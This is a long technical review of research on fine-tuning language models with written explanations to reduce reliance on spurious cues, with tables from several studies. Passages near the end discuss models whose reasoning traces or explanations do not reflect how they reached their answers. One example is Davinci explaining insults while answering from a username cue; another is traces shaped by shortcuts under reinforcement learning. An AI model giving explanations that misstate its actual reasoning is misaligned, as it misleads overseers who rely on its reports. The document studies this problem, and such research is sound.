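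The GPT-3 models were probably smaller than Ludan and colleagues thought. They give 2.7 billion parameters for Ada, 6.7 billion for Babbage and 13 billion for Curie. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, compared the three models' benchmark scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and found that they matched the scores of models with about 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes an OpenAI list that pairs Curie with the 6.7-billion model and Babbage with one of about a billion. The models' order by size stays the same, but explanations may start to help in smaller models than the paper implies.

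### Four times as much training data

The team expected more training items to make a perfect cue easier to learn. They tested this on ComVE and SBIC with two cues that had caused little trouble for explanations to fix, or that explanations had failed to fix:

| Task and cue | Accuracy, 1,000 items | Accuracy, 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE, present tense | 93.6% → 93.0% | 81.6% → 94.8% |
| ComVE, long input | 91.4% → 89.4% | 83.2% → 89.0% |
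| SBIC, present tense | 78.6% → 77.4% | 65.4% → 77.0% |

With 1,000 items, standard fine-tuning on labels alone did slightly better than fine-tuning with explanations in all three cases. With 4,000, fine-tuning with explanations did better by 6 to 13 points, mainly because standard fine-tuning got worse. On ComVE, the correlation with the present-tense cue rose from 0.07 to 0.32 under standard fine-tuning but stayed close to zero under fine-tuning with explanations. A model that doesn't learn to use a perfect cue from a small dataset can thus still learn to use it from a larger one.

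The paper lists a fourth case, long inputs on SBIC, but its "4,000-item" accuracies and correlations are identical to the 1,000-item results in the main table. They were probably copied by mistake, so the reported average advantage of 8.4 points for 4,000 items includes a 1,000-item result.

The two sets of runs differed in learning rate and number of passes as well as number of items. To save money, the team went through the 4,000 items once, with a higher learning rate, and through the 1,000 items four times, so both models processed 4,000 examples in total. There were also no 4,000-item controls for ComVE and SBIC. The rise in the correlations suggests that the standard models relied more on the cue, but the learning rate may have contributed.

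On e-SNLI at full cue strength, quadrupling the training data hardly changed the result of standard fine-tuning, which went from 61.4% to 58.8%. Fine-tuning with explanations improved from 79.8% to 87.6%, which widened the gap. Davinci may have learned to write better explanations from the additional examples.

### Cues specific to one dataset

Ludan and colleagues also tested one cue designed for each dataset, to imitate cues that might occur there naturally.

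| Task and cue | Accuracy drop (points) | Prediction-cue correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, a word such as "woman" in the premise | −35.8 → −2.6 | 0.684 → 0.080 |
| CREAK, a claim that surprises GPT-2 | −3.7 → −6.0 | 0.112 → −0.026 |
| ComVE, a noun as the first differing word | −3.4 → −5.3 | 0.055 → 0.097 |
| SBIC, a username | −36.4 → −36.7 | 0.991 → 0.915 |

On e-SNLI, Davinci scored 55.8% when fine-tuned on labels alone and 86.6% when fine-tuned with explanations. On CREAK and ComVE, the model fine-tuned on labels alone had barely used the cue, and adding explanations made the drop in accuracy slightly larger.

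The username cue is a serious exception to the rule that explanations help most when reliance is heavy. Davinci followed this cue on nearly every item, and explanations made almost no difference. Accuracy was lower with explanations (38.3%) than without them (42.6%). Yet the paper's opening illustration uses the same cue to show explanations working. In that example, the standard model calls a harmless post offensive because it mentions a username.

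Ludan and colleagues suggest that the "@" sign is too easy to detect. That fits the evidence that models tend to rely on features they can extract easily, but it can't be the full explanation, because "woman" is a single word and also easy to detect. The two-part pattern of the SBIC explanations could account for the difference. An e-SNLI explanation has to relate the premise to the hypothesis, and the presence of "woman" in the premise doesn't determine how. Nobody has tested this by giving SBIC more varied explanations.

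### Explanations in the prompt

Writing 1,000 explanations is expensive, so the team also tried a cheaper fix. They prompted the Davinci models already fine-tuned on skewed e-SNLI labels with ten unskewed examples, which had either labels alone or both labels and explanations.

| Cue | No examples | Ten examples with labels | Ten examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | 69.8% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
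| Present tense | 76.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Semantic cluster | 70.6% | 71.2% | 62.8% |
| Plural noun | 69.0% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| Average | 71.4% | 79.8% | 74.4% |

Ten labelled examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but adding explanations to them made the results worse for every cue. These models had learned to output a label immediately, so a prompt that asked for an explanation first was unlike anything in their fine-tuning. The benefit of explanations in the main experiment therefore seems to depend on training the model to write them.

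The examples did almost nothing against the cluster cue, while fine-tuning with explanations worked well against it. That failure limits the examples' usefulness, because this is the cue people are least likely to notice, and they usually have to know a cue to pick examples in which it doesn't predict the label.

### Do the conflicting figures change the conclusion?

Ludan and colleagues write that explanations reduced the average drop on CREAK by 11.3 points and raised accuracy after skewed training by 12.1 points, but their table gives 9.1 and 10.0. The higher figures would be correct if average accuracy with explanations were 81.2% instead of 79.1%, so they may come from an older set of runs. The results for individual cues support the table, and the abstract published with the conference paper also uses 9.1. The same error raises the reported average accuracy gain across all tasks from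 6.3 points to 6.9.

Two tables give different scores for standard fine-tuning on e-SNLI with the present-tense cue, 76.0% and 85.8%. This discrepancy is potentially more damaging because fine-tuning with explanations raised the score by 10.6 points in the main table but only 2.2 points in the table for a follow-up experiment.

On e-SNLI, even with the less favourable present-tense results and the lower of the two published control accuracies for standard fine-tuning, explanations still reduce the average drop by almost 10 points, compared with 15.4 in the main table. Variation of this size could easily produce or erase the differences on ComVE, and perhaps those on SBIC.

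### What has happened since 2023?

Researchers can no longer repeat the GPT-3 experiments exactly, because OpenAI retired Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced the retirement in 2023 and required developers to redo any fine-tuning on replacement models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new fine-tuning on the two direct replacements ended on 28 October 2024. T5, BART and OPT are still available, but explanations worked least well for these models.

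Newer models would also be better at the task before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, Davinci scored 51.4% on the two-label version of e-SNLI, or 59.0% with ten examples in the prompt, so it had to learn the task from the same 1,000 items that contained the cue. A recent model such as OLMo 3 32B already scores 89.3% on MNLI with no further training. It might have less use for a planted cue, or it might learn the cue just as quickly because nothing in the skewed data penalizes using it. A new experiment is needed to find out which.

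Later studies with planted cues have addressed other questions. Shuieh and colleagues, for example, planted cues in the training data of Llama 3 models and compared training objectives. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) fine-tunes models to give labels with explanations and tests them on unfamiliar inference datasets, but it does not plant a cue.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the original comparison of labels with explanations. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance, using 10,000 training conversations from each of six datasets. In all 18 combinations of dataset and quality, models trained on ratings and explanations predicted the ratings of test conversations better than models trained on ratings alone. By contrast, explanations slightly reduced Davinci's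 accuracy when no cue was planted. One possible reason for the difference is that Shah and colleagues' ratings-only models often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations did not. However, other language models had written both the ratings and the explanations, and the test conversations came from the same sources as the training ones. A model that had learned a quirk of those ratings would have scored well, so the study provides no direct evidence about spurious cues.

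More relevant evidence comes from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), which describes a model trained to detect bias in other language models' verdicts, such as a preference for longer answers. A version trained on labels alone did well on the original test set but failed when the input format changed, and its accuracy on one kind of bias fell to zero. A version trained to write out its reasoning remained accurate. This agrees with Ludan and colleagues' main result. However, the label-only version also had a different output layer, which chose between two classes instead of generating text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the output layer.

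*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports a less favourable result on theory of mind, tested here with questions about what the characters in a story believe. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a dataset that a model can largely solve through shortcuts. One version of each model reasoned in writing before answering, and the other answered directly. Both versions scored above 93% on new items from the same dataset. On a different theory-of-mind dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.3% with reasoning and 32.0% without, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.3% with reasoning and 34.0% without.

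Written reasoning therefore doesn't automatically keep a model from relying on planted cues. Ludan and colleagues' models learned from explanations that people wrote about each item, so the training data pointed to relevant features. Reinforcement learning of this kind typically rewards the final answer, so a model that reaches it by a shortcut gets the same reward whatever reasoning it writes first.

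## Does it matter what the explanations say, and does the model use them?

Ludan and colleagues expected explanations to work by pointing the model to relevant features, but at least three other accounts also fit the improvement on e-SNLI and CREAK. Writing explanations might act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. It might dilute the training signal from the label, which becomes one of many words the model has to predict. Or, if the explanation comes first, the model might base its answer on the text it has just written instead of on the cue.

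The accounts differ in what they predict when an experimenter changes the explanations:

| Account | Explanations taken from other items | Meaningless text of the same length | Explanation written after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | Little or no benefit | No benefit | Some benefit possible |
| Regularisation | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| Dilution | Benefit, but slower learning of the task | Benefit, but slower learning of the task | Benefit, but slower learning of the task |
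| Answer based on the explanation | Little benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

### Explanations that belong to other items

Ludan and colleagues gave each training item in CREAK and e-SNLI the explanation of another item with the same label. The claim about the Liberty Bell would come with an explanation of some other true claim. They then fine-tuned Davinci on skewed data with three of the main cues (length, present tense and semantic cluster). Compared with labels alone, the permuted explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points on average, and the real ones by 10.25.

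| | Labels only | Permuted explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, accuracy after skewed training | 68.1% | 72.6% | 79.7% |
| CREAK, average correlation as published | 0.572 | 0.116 | 0.253 |
| CREAK, average correlation ignoring signs | 0.572 | 0.401 | 0.253 |
| CREAK, share of items on which it used the cue | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| e-SNLI, accuracy after skewed training | 75.4% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
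| e-SNLI, average correlation as published | 0.426 | 0.134 | 0.192 |
| e-SNLI, average correlation ignoring signs | 0.426 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| e-SNLI, share of items on which it used the cue | 39% | 34% | 13% |

Permuted explanations look better than real ones in the published correlations only because averaging lets negative values cancel positive ones. For the cluster cue, the correlation was −0.427 on CREAK and −0.303 on e-SNLI. These values cancel the positive ones for length and tense, even though a model whose answers go against a cue is still using it. The last row for each task, which I calculated from the accuracies alone, agrees well with the averages that ignore signs.

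It would be odd for a model to learn the reverse of a perfect correlation. The clustering program numbers its two clusters arbitrarily, so perhaps the team reran it and the numbers were swapped.

The 2.85-point gain is also uncertain because there are two conflicting scores for labels alone on e-SNLI with the present-tense cue. It is based on the higher score, and using the lower one would raise it to about 4.5 points. The 7.4-point advantage of real explanations over permuted ones doesn't depend on this choice and is the best evidence that relevance matters.

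Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant explanations may "distract" the model from the cue, which would fit either regularisation or dilution. But a permuted explanation taken from an item with the same label still reveals that label. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a T5 model to predict e-SNLI labels from the human explanations alone, and it was right 97.7% of the time. The permutation experiment therefore cannot show whether text with no link to the label would have helped.

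Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the regularisation account on natural cues. They trained BART-large on 1,000 SNLI items with labels alone, or with real or shuffled explanations added, and averaged the results over five runs. They evaluated the models on test sets that included HANS; CAD, whose items people had edited to change the label; and a hard subset of ordinary test items on which natural cues point to the wrong label.

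| Measure | Labels only | Change with real explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| CAD | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Items a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Hard subset | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Gap between easy and hard subsets (lower is better) | 14.7 points | −2.0 | +4.2 |

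Shuffled explanations made the model worse on every test except HANS, where it was at chance anyway. Some of the changes are within the noise, but shuffled explanations also lowered three other models' accuracy on the ordinary test. If any extra text regularised the model usefully, shuffled explanations should have improved accuracy.

Two differences between the experiments could explain why mismatched explanations helped slightly in one and hurt in the other. Ludan and colleagues planted a perfect cue, so a model could benefit greatly from anything that made it rely on the cue less. They also kept each explanation consistent with its label. Ross and colleagues describe only shuffling the explanations so that they no longer fit their items, which may have paired some labels with explanations for a different label.

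### Meaningless text

Shah and colleagues replaced the explanations in their conversation-rating data with random words. Averaged over seven test sets, the squared error for naturalness fell from 0.0179 with ratings alone to 0.0124 with real explanations. Random dictionary words gave about a fifth of that improvement. Random words taken from the explanations gave a little under half, and words taken from explanations of conversations with the same rating gave slightly more than half. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from vocabulary, even without grammar, and little comes from extra length alone.

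A more tightly controlled experiment found no benefit from length alone. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a model with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. One version also learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, training on reasons raised accuracy by 4.0 points, while training on content-free sentences of the same length added nothing. In the version with reasons, the verdict was one of about 37 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model had to predict. The verdict's training signal was therefore severely diluted in both conditions, so dilution can't explain why only the reasons helped.

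With the reasons, the model also flagged fewer harmless prompts that looked harmful, 29.1% compared with 66.0% without them. It caught more of the truly toxic prompts too, 88.4% compared with 81.8%, so it had not simply become more lenient. This is only indirect evidence about cues, since the team didn't plant any.

Work on problem-solving gives less support to the relevance account. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained some models on mazes with correct records of the search for a path, and others with records swapped between mazes. The models trained on swapped records did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and much better than models trained on solutions alone. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared correct reasoning, incorrect reasoning and answers alone on three question-answering datasets, and each condition did best on one. Irrelevant text can evidently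 help some models solve some problems. But these experiments measured accuracy, and a model can become more accurate without relying less on a cue.

### Machine-written explanations

If the relevance of an explanation is what matters, it shouldn't matter who wrote it. Ludan and colleagues tested this by having Davinci write the explanations itself. They started with ten human-written examples, showed Davinci a new item with its correct label, added the resulting explanation to the pool, and repeated this until every training item had one.

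When the training data was skewed, fine-tuning on these machine-written explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and about 13 for human-written ones. On CREAK, the machine-written explanations reduced the correlation between predictions and the cue slightly more, by 0.347 against 0.308. The Davinci model that wrote them had not been fine-tuned on the skewed data, so it would not be expected to mention the planted cue.

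This makes the method much cheaper, but it depends on correct labels, because a model can usually write a plausible justification for a wrong one. The method can also hurt performance on harder tasks even when the answers are correct. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which training on reasoning written towards a known answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 points on the hardest problems.

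### Reasons for the right answer and against the wrong ones

Researchers can use ECQA, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, to compare different kinds of relevant content. For a question about where you would get a dog if you don't have one, the positive explanation is that pet stores sell animals. The negative explanation gives reasons against the other options, such as that dogs in a park are strays and unsuitable as pets. A third version combines the two in one paragraph.

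Ross and colleagues trained four models on 1,000 questions with each kind of explanation. The table shows the change in ordinary test accuracy compared with training on answers alone.

| Model | Answers only | Positive | Combined | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 32.4% | 0.0 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| BART-large | 48.3% | +2.2 | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| GPT2-medium | 30.6% | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| T5-large | 60.4% | +1.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

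Negative explanations were the least useful for every model. On the hard subset, BART-large gained 2.2 points with positive explanations and lost 3.7 with negative ones. Ross and colleagues suggest positive explanations work better because they stay closer to the topic of the right answer. They write that the other models follow a similar trend, but GPT2-medium gained from all three kinds of explanation, and gained most from the combined kind.

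The explanations' length could also be responsible for the losses. Positive explanations average 29 tokens, and the other two kinds about 60. The team tried to rule this out by truncating the other two kinds to 96 tokens, the maximum for positive explanations, and the losses remained. But a typical 60-token explanation is already under that limit, so it was still about twice as long as a typical positive one.

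Explanations can also contain spurious cues. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found signs that models given ECQA explanations as input learn to associate sentence order with the correct answer, and recommended shuffling the sentences before training.

### Before or after the label

Ludan and colleagues put the explanation before the label, and Ross and colleagues put it after. With the label *y* before the explanation *e*, the model learns

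*P*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) × *P*(*e* | *x*, *y*).

The model gives its answer before its explanation, so stopping it after the label would not change its accuracy. Explanations can still help, but only by changing the model's weights during training. In a skewed training set, the cue is enough to predict the label, just as in standard fine-tuning.

The order of the explanation and the answer matters a great deal when a model needs the explanation to work something out. In *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022), moving the output ahead of the explanation in a prompt cut accuracy from 95.2% to 30%. For fine-tuning, however, Alderete and colleagues report that Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) got better results with the explanation after the label on every model and dataset they tested.

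One reason may be that a bad explanation can't spoil a label that comes before it. BART-base did no better than chance on e-SNLI when Ludan and colleagues put explanations first, but when Ross and colleagues trained it on 1,000 items with explanations last, its accuracy rose slightly, from 75.4% to 75.6%. The order may not be the only cause, since Ross and colleagues also included a copy of every item without an explanation, partly to stop the model from concentrating on the explanations.

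Neither team tried both orders. Alderete and colleagues found a gain with the reason last, which shows that a model can benefit from learning to write an explanation without reading it. These experiments didn't test whether that benefit is enough to overcome a perfect planted cue.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

A model can learn to give plausible explanations without using them. Ludan and colleagues don't claim that the explanations reveal how the model reached its answer, and their username experiment suggests that sometimes the explanations don't. Davinci had learned to explain what each post implied, so it was presumably writing about insults while basing its answers on the "@" sign.

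Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two checks on whether a model's labels and explanations are connected. One adds noise to the input and compares how quickly the labels and explanations deteriorate. The other compares which input words most influence each. T5-base did well on both checks for e-SNLI and for a version of CommonsenseQA with explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat this connection as necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. For example, if a planted cue determines both the label and the kind of explanation, the two will be closely connected, but the explanation will still omit the cue.

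Another test inserts a word into the input. If the label changes, the new explanation should mention the word. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) found failures on 37% to 59% of items, depending on the model and dataset. These figures are high partly because the test tries many insertions and counts an item as a failure if any of them exposes one. The test is uninformative when the label doesn't change. Researchers still use the test on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

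### Reasoning traces under shortcuts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted a cue in mathematics problems by numbering each question with its answer, then trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning. They counted a reasoning trace (the text the model writes before its answer) as shortcut reasoning if the model answered correctly with the number and incorrectly without it.

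After each step of a trace, the team measured how committed the model was to a final answer. In shortcut reasoning, the model typically settled on an answer early and then wrote the remaining steps, whereas its confidence otherwise grew gradually. Using this difference to detect shortcut traces gave an F1 score of 0.904 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o, which saw only the text of the traces, scored 0.622. Early commitment was a much weaker sign in some other conditions. For code problems with an openly stated hint, it ranked a shortcut trace above a non-shortcut one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

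Some shortcut traces are visibly bad. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, the theory-of-mind training data was so regular that naming the only room in a story answered most questions about rooms. After reinforcement learning on this data, a language model judge's rating of the traces' logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, while its rating of their faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. The traces had stopped inventing events, but they no longer supported the answers, a problem that the model's high accuracy on the same dataset did not reveal.

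Even without a planted shortcut, a model can give a correct answer with an invalid trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the share of correct answers that had invalid traces rose from 0.5% on arithmetic problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on those with 23.

### What happens when someone changes the trace?

Putting errors into a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes can overstate how much the model uses that reasoning, as Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points. With the answer line removed beforehand, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so most of the original drop reflected sensitivity to the stated answer rather than to the reasoning.

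Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The effect almost disappeared in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, which followed a wrong answer line only 1% of the time. Garcia also found that when models generated their own reasoning, they had settled on their answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. This is compatible with the early commitment that Zhang, Liu and colleagues observed, because Garcia's problems had no planted shortcut. But Garcia's finding means that a model's response to a finished text is poor evidence of how it would have produced that text.

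The same problem would affect a test on models trained like Davinci. If an experimenter swapped an e-SNLI explanation for one with a different label and the model's answer changed, the model might only have inferred the label from the explanation's wording. A better swap would change the argument while keeping the wording equally typical of both labels.

Whether a model learns to use a written step also depends on how reliable that step was in training. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. A typical sequence is 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. If someone changes the middle step to 20 − 19, a network that reasons stepwise answers 1, while one that skips the step still answers 96.

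The networks reasoned stepwise when few of the middle steps in the training data were wrong. Above a critical error rate, they still wrote the middle step but did not use it to answer. Explanation-based fine-tuning with unreliable explanations might likewise teach a model to write explanations without using them. The critical rate probably won't carry over to language models, since it varied even between versions of this arithmetic task.

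## Do explanations help against naturally occurring cues and on other tasks?

Explanations worked best against planted cues that predicted every training label. Natural cues are much weaker, and many occur together, so the benefit may not carry over. Ross and colleagues (2022) found that explanations tended to help slightly when training data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* (2023), Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues reported large gains with more data than Ross's team had used. More recent studies cover more tasks but mostly measure ordinary accuracy.

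### Six small models on ordinary data

Ross and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained on 1,000 to 100,000 items from SNLI and on 1,000, 5,000 or all 7,598 training questions from CommonsenseQA. In every setting they also trained a control on labels alone. They used five random seeds per setting for inference and ten for commonsense, which required more than 700 models in total.

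The models generated the label first and then the explanation, because earlier work had found this order more accurate. The standard T5 had already been trained on the whole SNLI training set, so the team used a version trained without it.

HANS and CAD test only natural-language inference, and the team knew of no equivalent for CommonsenseQA. They therefore also picked out a hard subset of the ordinary test items for each task.

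### Finding the hard items

The procedure starts with a statistical test from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a word appears in *n* training items, a share *p̂* of them have a certain label, and that label's share of the whole dataset is *p*₀. The standard z-statistic for a proportion is

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

All 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI are labelled contradiction, so *p̂* = 1. With *p*₀ = 1/3, z is about 60. Ross and colleagues report a z of 68.4 for the single word "nobody". After removing very rare and very common features, they counted any feature with z above 2 as a cue.

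The strongest cue in SNLI was high word overlap, where at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. It had a z-statistic of 140 for entailment. The words "for" and "to", which often introduce a purpose, were associated with the neutral label (z = 94 and 83). In CommonsenseQA, the features were words in the answer options, and the strongest, "fountain", had a z-statistic of only 3.5.

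SNLI had 3,496 cue features and CommonsenseQA had 43, partly because SNLI is larger and z grows with the square root of *n*. A word that appears in 10,000 SNLI pairs passes the test if 34.3% of them have a certain label, compared with an expected 33.3%. Some of the CommonsenseQA cues may be false positives, since about 2.3% of unrelated words would have a z above 2 by chance, and 1,900 such words would be enough to produce 43 cues.

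One can convert z into the cue strength used for planted cues. With *N* items in the dataset, the Matthews coefficient is

cue strength = z / √(*N* − *n*).

SNLI has 549,339 training items, which gives "nobody" a strength of about 0.09. Word overlap has a strength between 0.19 and 0.24, depending on how many pairs have it. The strength of "fountain" is roughly 0.02 if each answer option counts as an item.

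A test item is hard if it contains cues only for wrong labels, and easy if it contains cues only for the correct one. The team left out items with cues of both kinds. With thousands of cues, most SNLI sentence pairs contain some that conflict, so only 333 hard and 76 easy items remained from the test set of about 10,000. CommonsenseQA yielded 372 hard items and 82 easy ones.

Two percentage points on SNLI's hard subset amount to about seven items. The published error bars include variation between training runs but not the sampling error from such a small test set, which is about 2.4 points for a single accuracy of 74%.

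SNLI's hard subset is harder than the full test set, as intended. Trained on 1,000 labels, BART-base scored 56.9% on the hard subset and 75.4% on the full set. In CommonsenseQA, however, BART-large scored 49.0% on the hard subset and 48.3% overall, so the "hard" questions were no harder than average. Ross and colleagues suggest that the whole CommonsenseQA test set is already hard because it has so few cues to exploit.

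### What explanations changed

With 1,000 SNLI items, explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 1 to 2 points on most tests. The other models for which exact figures are available gained less consistently:

| Change with explanations (points) | BART-base | GPT2-medium | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| CAD | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| HANS | +1.0 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
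| Items a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Hard subset | +1.4 | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| Gap between easy and hard subsets (lower is better) | −2.7 | −3.9 | +2.1 |

Only three of these 18 changes exceed twice their standard error: BART-base's gain on the hard subset, GPT2-medium's gain on HANS and T5-large's loss on HANS. The support for the conclusion that explanations help when data is scarce therefore comes mainly from BART-large and a general tendency in the BART and GPT2 models.

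With more data, explanations tended to hurt rather than help. For every model except BART-large, they lowered accuracy on the hard subset and on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. BART-base also got worse on HANS. The T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every data size, but the gap between T5-large's accuracy on the easy and hard subsets narrowed at 5,000 items and above.

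The commonsense results were mixed. Explanations generally helped the large versions of BART and GPT2, but with all 7,598 questions they tended to hurt the smaller versions and both T5 models. On the hard subset, the gains were about the size of their standard errors, except for T5-base with 1,000 questions. Contrary to the general trend, GPT2-large's gap between the easy and hard subsets improved as the data grew.

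Within each family, the larger model usually benefited more. Size did not predict the benefit across families.

### Two challenge sets that disagree

Ross and colleagues also checked whether explanations help in the same settings on different tests. For each setting, they measured how much explanations changed the score on each test, then correlated these changes across settings. The correlation between HANS and CAD was only 0.271, so the change on one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the change on the other. Noise in the individual changes lowers the correlation, but anyone who had used only one of the two sets could easily have reached a different conclusion.

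HANS is a poor test for models this weak. With 1,000 training items, all four models in the detailed results scored between 50% and 53%, and a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. Such a model can raise its score just by giving that answer less often, for whatever reason. Explanations shuffled between items raised T5-large's HANS score by 3 points, although they made the model slightly worse on every other test.

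### Large gains on adversarial inference sets

Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned their models, although they call the method prompting. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis with the question "Is this true and why?" and learns to write, for example, "Yes it is entailment because", followed by an explanation. As in the 2022 study, the label comes first, and they trained a control on labels alone. They used a third of e-SNLI, about 183,000 items, and a third of ANLI.

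Each cell below gives accuracy with labels only, then with explanations. The hard subset here contains the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The HANS column headings give what the hypothesis repeats from the premise.

| Model | e-SNLI | Hard subset | ANLI, third round | HANS, neighbouring words | HANS, whole clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, 60M | 82.4 → 88.8 | 68.5 → 82.2 | 40.4 → 59.1 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
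| BART-base, 125M | 88.7 → 92.1 | 78.1 → 84.3 | 40.9 → 54.0 | 43.2 → 54.1 | 34.7 → 51.9 |
| BART-large, 400M | 90.4 → 93.8 | 81.5 → 84.9 | 46.5 → 59.6 | 27.3 → 63.7 | 22.4 → 63.8 |
| T5-large, 770M | 90.9 → 94.4 | 82.1 → 88.7 | 49.4 → 68.0 | 35.6 → 27.6 | 19.6 → 9.9 |
| T5-3B | 91.7 → 95.1 | 84.0 → 89.7 | 57.9 → 74.8 | 46.3 → 30.3 | 38.6 → 17.1 |
| T0, 11B | 91.0 → 91.9 | 83.0 → 84.5 | 55.0 → 59.9 | 20.5 → 37.9 | 24.3 → 53.9 |

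T0, a version of T5 trained further on many tasks, had a quarter of the batch size and half the input length of the other models, so its smaller gains are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that explanations weaken the effect of superficial cues, but the results in the first two columns don't require that conclusion. For T5-3B, explanations removed 41% of the errors on ordinary e-SNLI items and 36% of those on the hard subset. The figures are 30% and 28% for BART-base, and 38% and 37% for T5-large. If explanations worked mainly by making models ignore cues, they should have removed a larger share of the errors on the hard subset, where cues mislead. Only T5-small shows that pattern, and the other models seem simply to have become better at inference.

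HANS tests one cue much more directly, and the results differ by model family. BART improved a lot on both kinds of pair in the table, while T5 got worse at every size. T0 improved even though it is derived from T5. Ross's team also found that explanations hurt T5 on HANS, so the T5 result is one of the few that two teams have reached independently, though neither team can explain it.

The team's two direct analyses of cues are less convincing than the accuracy results. In one, they trained T0 on hypotheses without premises. It reached 63.7% when trained with labels only, but 33.1%, which is chance, when trained with explanations. They infer that explanations stop a model from learning cues. But a model that writes the label before the explanation has the same evidence for that label as the labels-only model. Since T0 had only the cues to learn from here, its chance-level score may mean that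 training failed. Training can fail in this set-up. When the team replaced the explanations with random words, T0 scored 0%, far below guessing, presumably because it no longer produced usable labels.

The other analysis measured how strongly words in the hypothesis are associated with the labels in the training data. The association between "frowning" and contradiction fell from about 0.1 to zero when explanations were added. Adding text after a label can't change how often that label occurs with "frowning", so the fall probably comes from counting the explanation's words as additional outputs.

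### Explanations that select part of the input

An explanation can also be an extract from the input. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Chen, He and colleagues studied models in which one part selects words or sentences from the input and a second part predicts the answer from that selection alone. If the first part leaves out a misleading sentence, the second never receives it.

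The team added a sentence to each test item without changing the right answer. Random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered every model's score by only a point or two. A sentence written to resemble the question or the relevant opinion lowered scores far more. The table shows accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD, before and after adding this kind of sentence. The control model reads the full text.

| Task | Full text | Extract | Extract, trained on human selections |
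|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | – |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | – |

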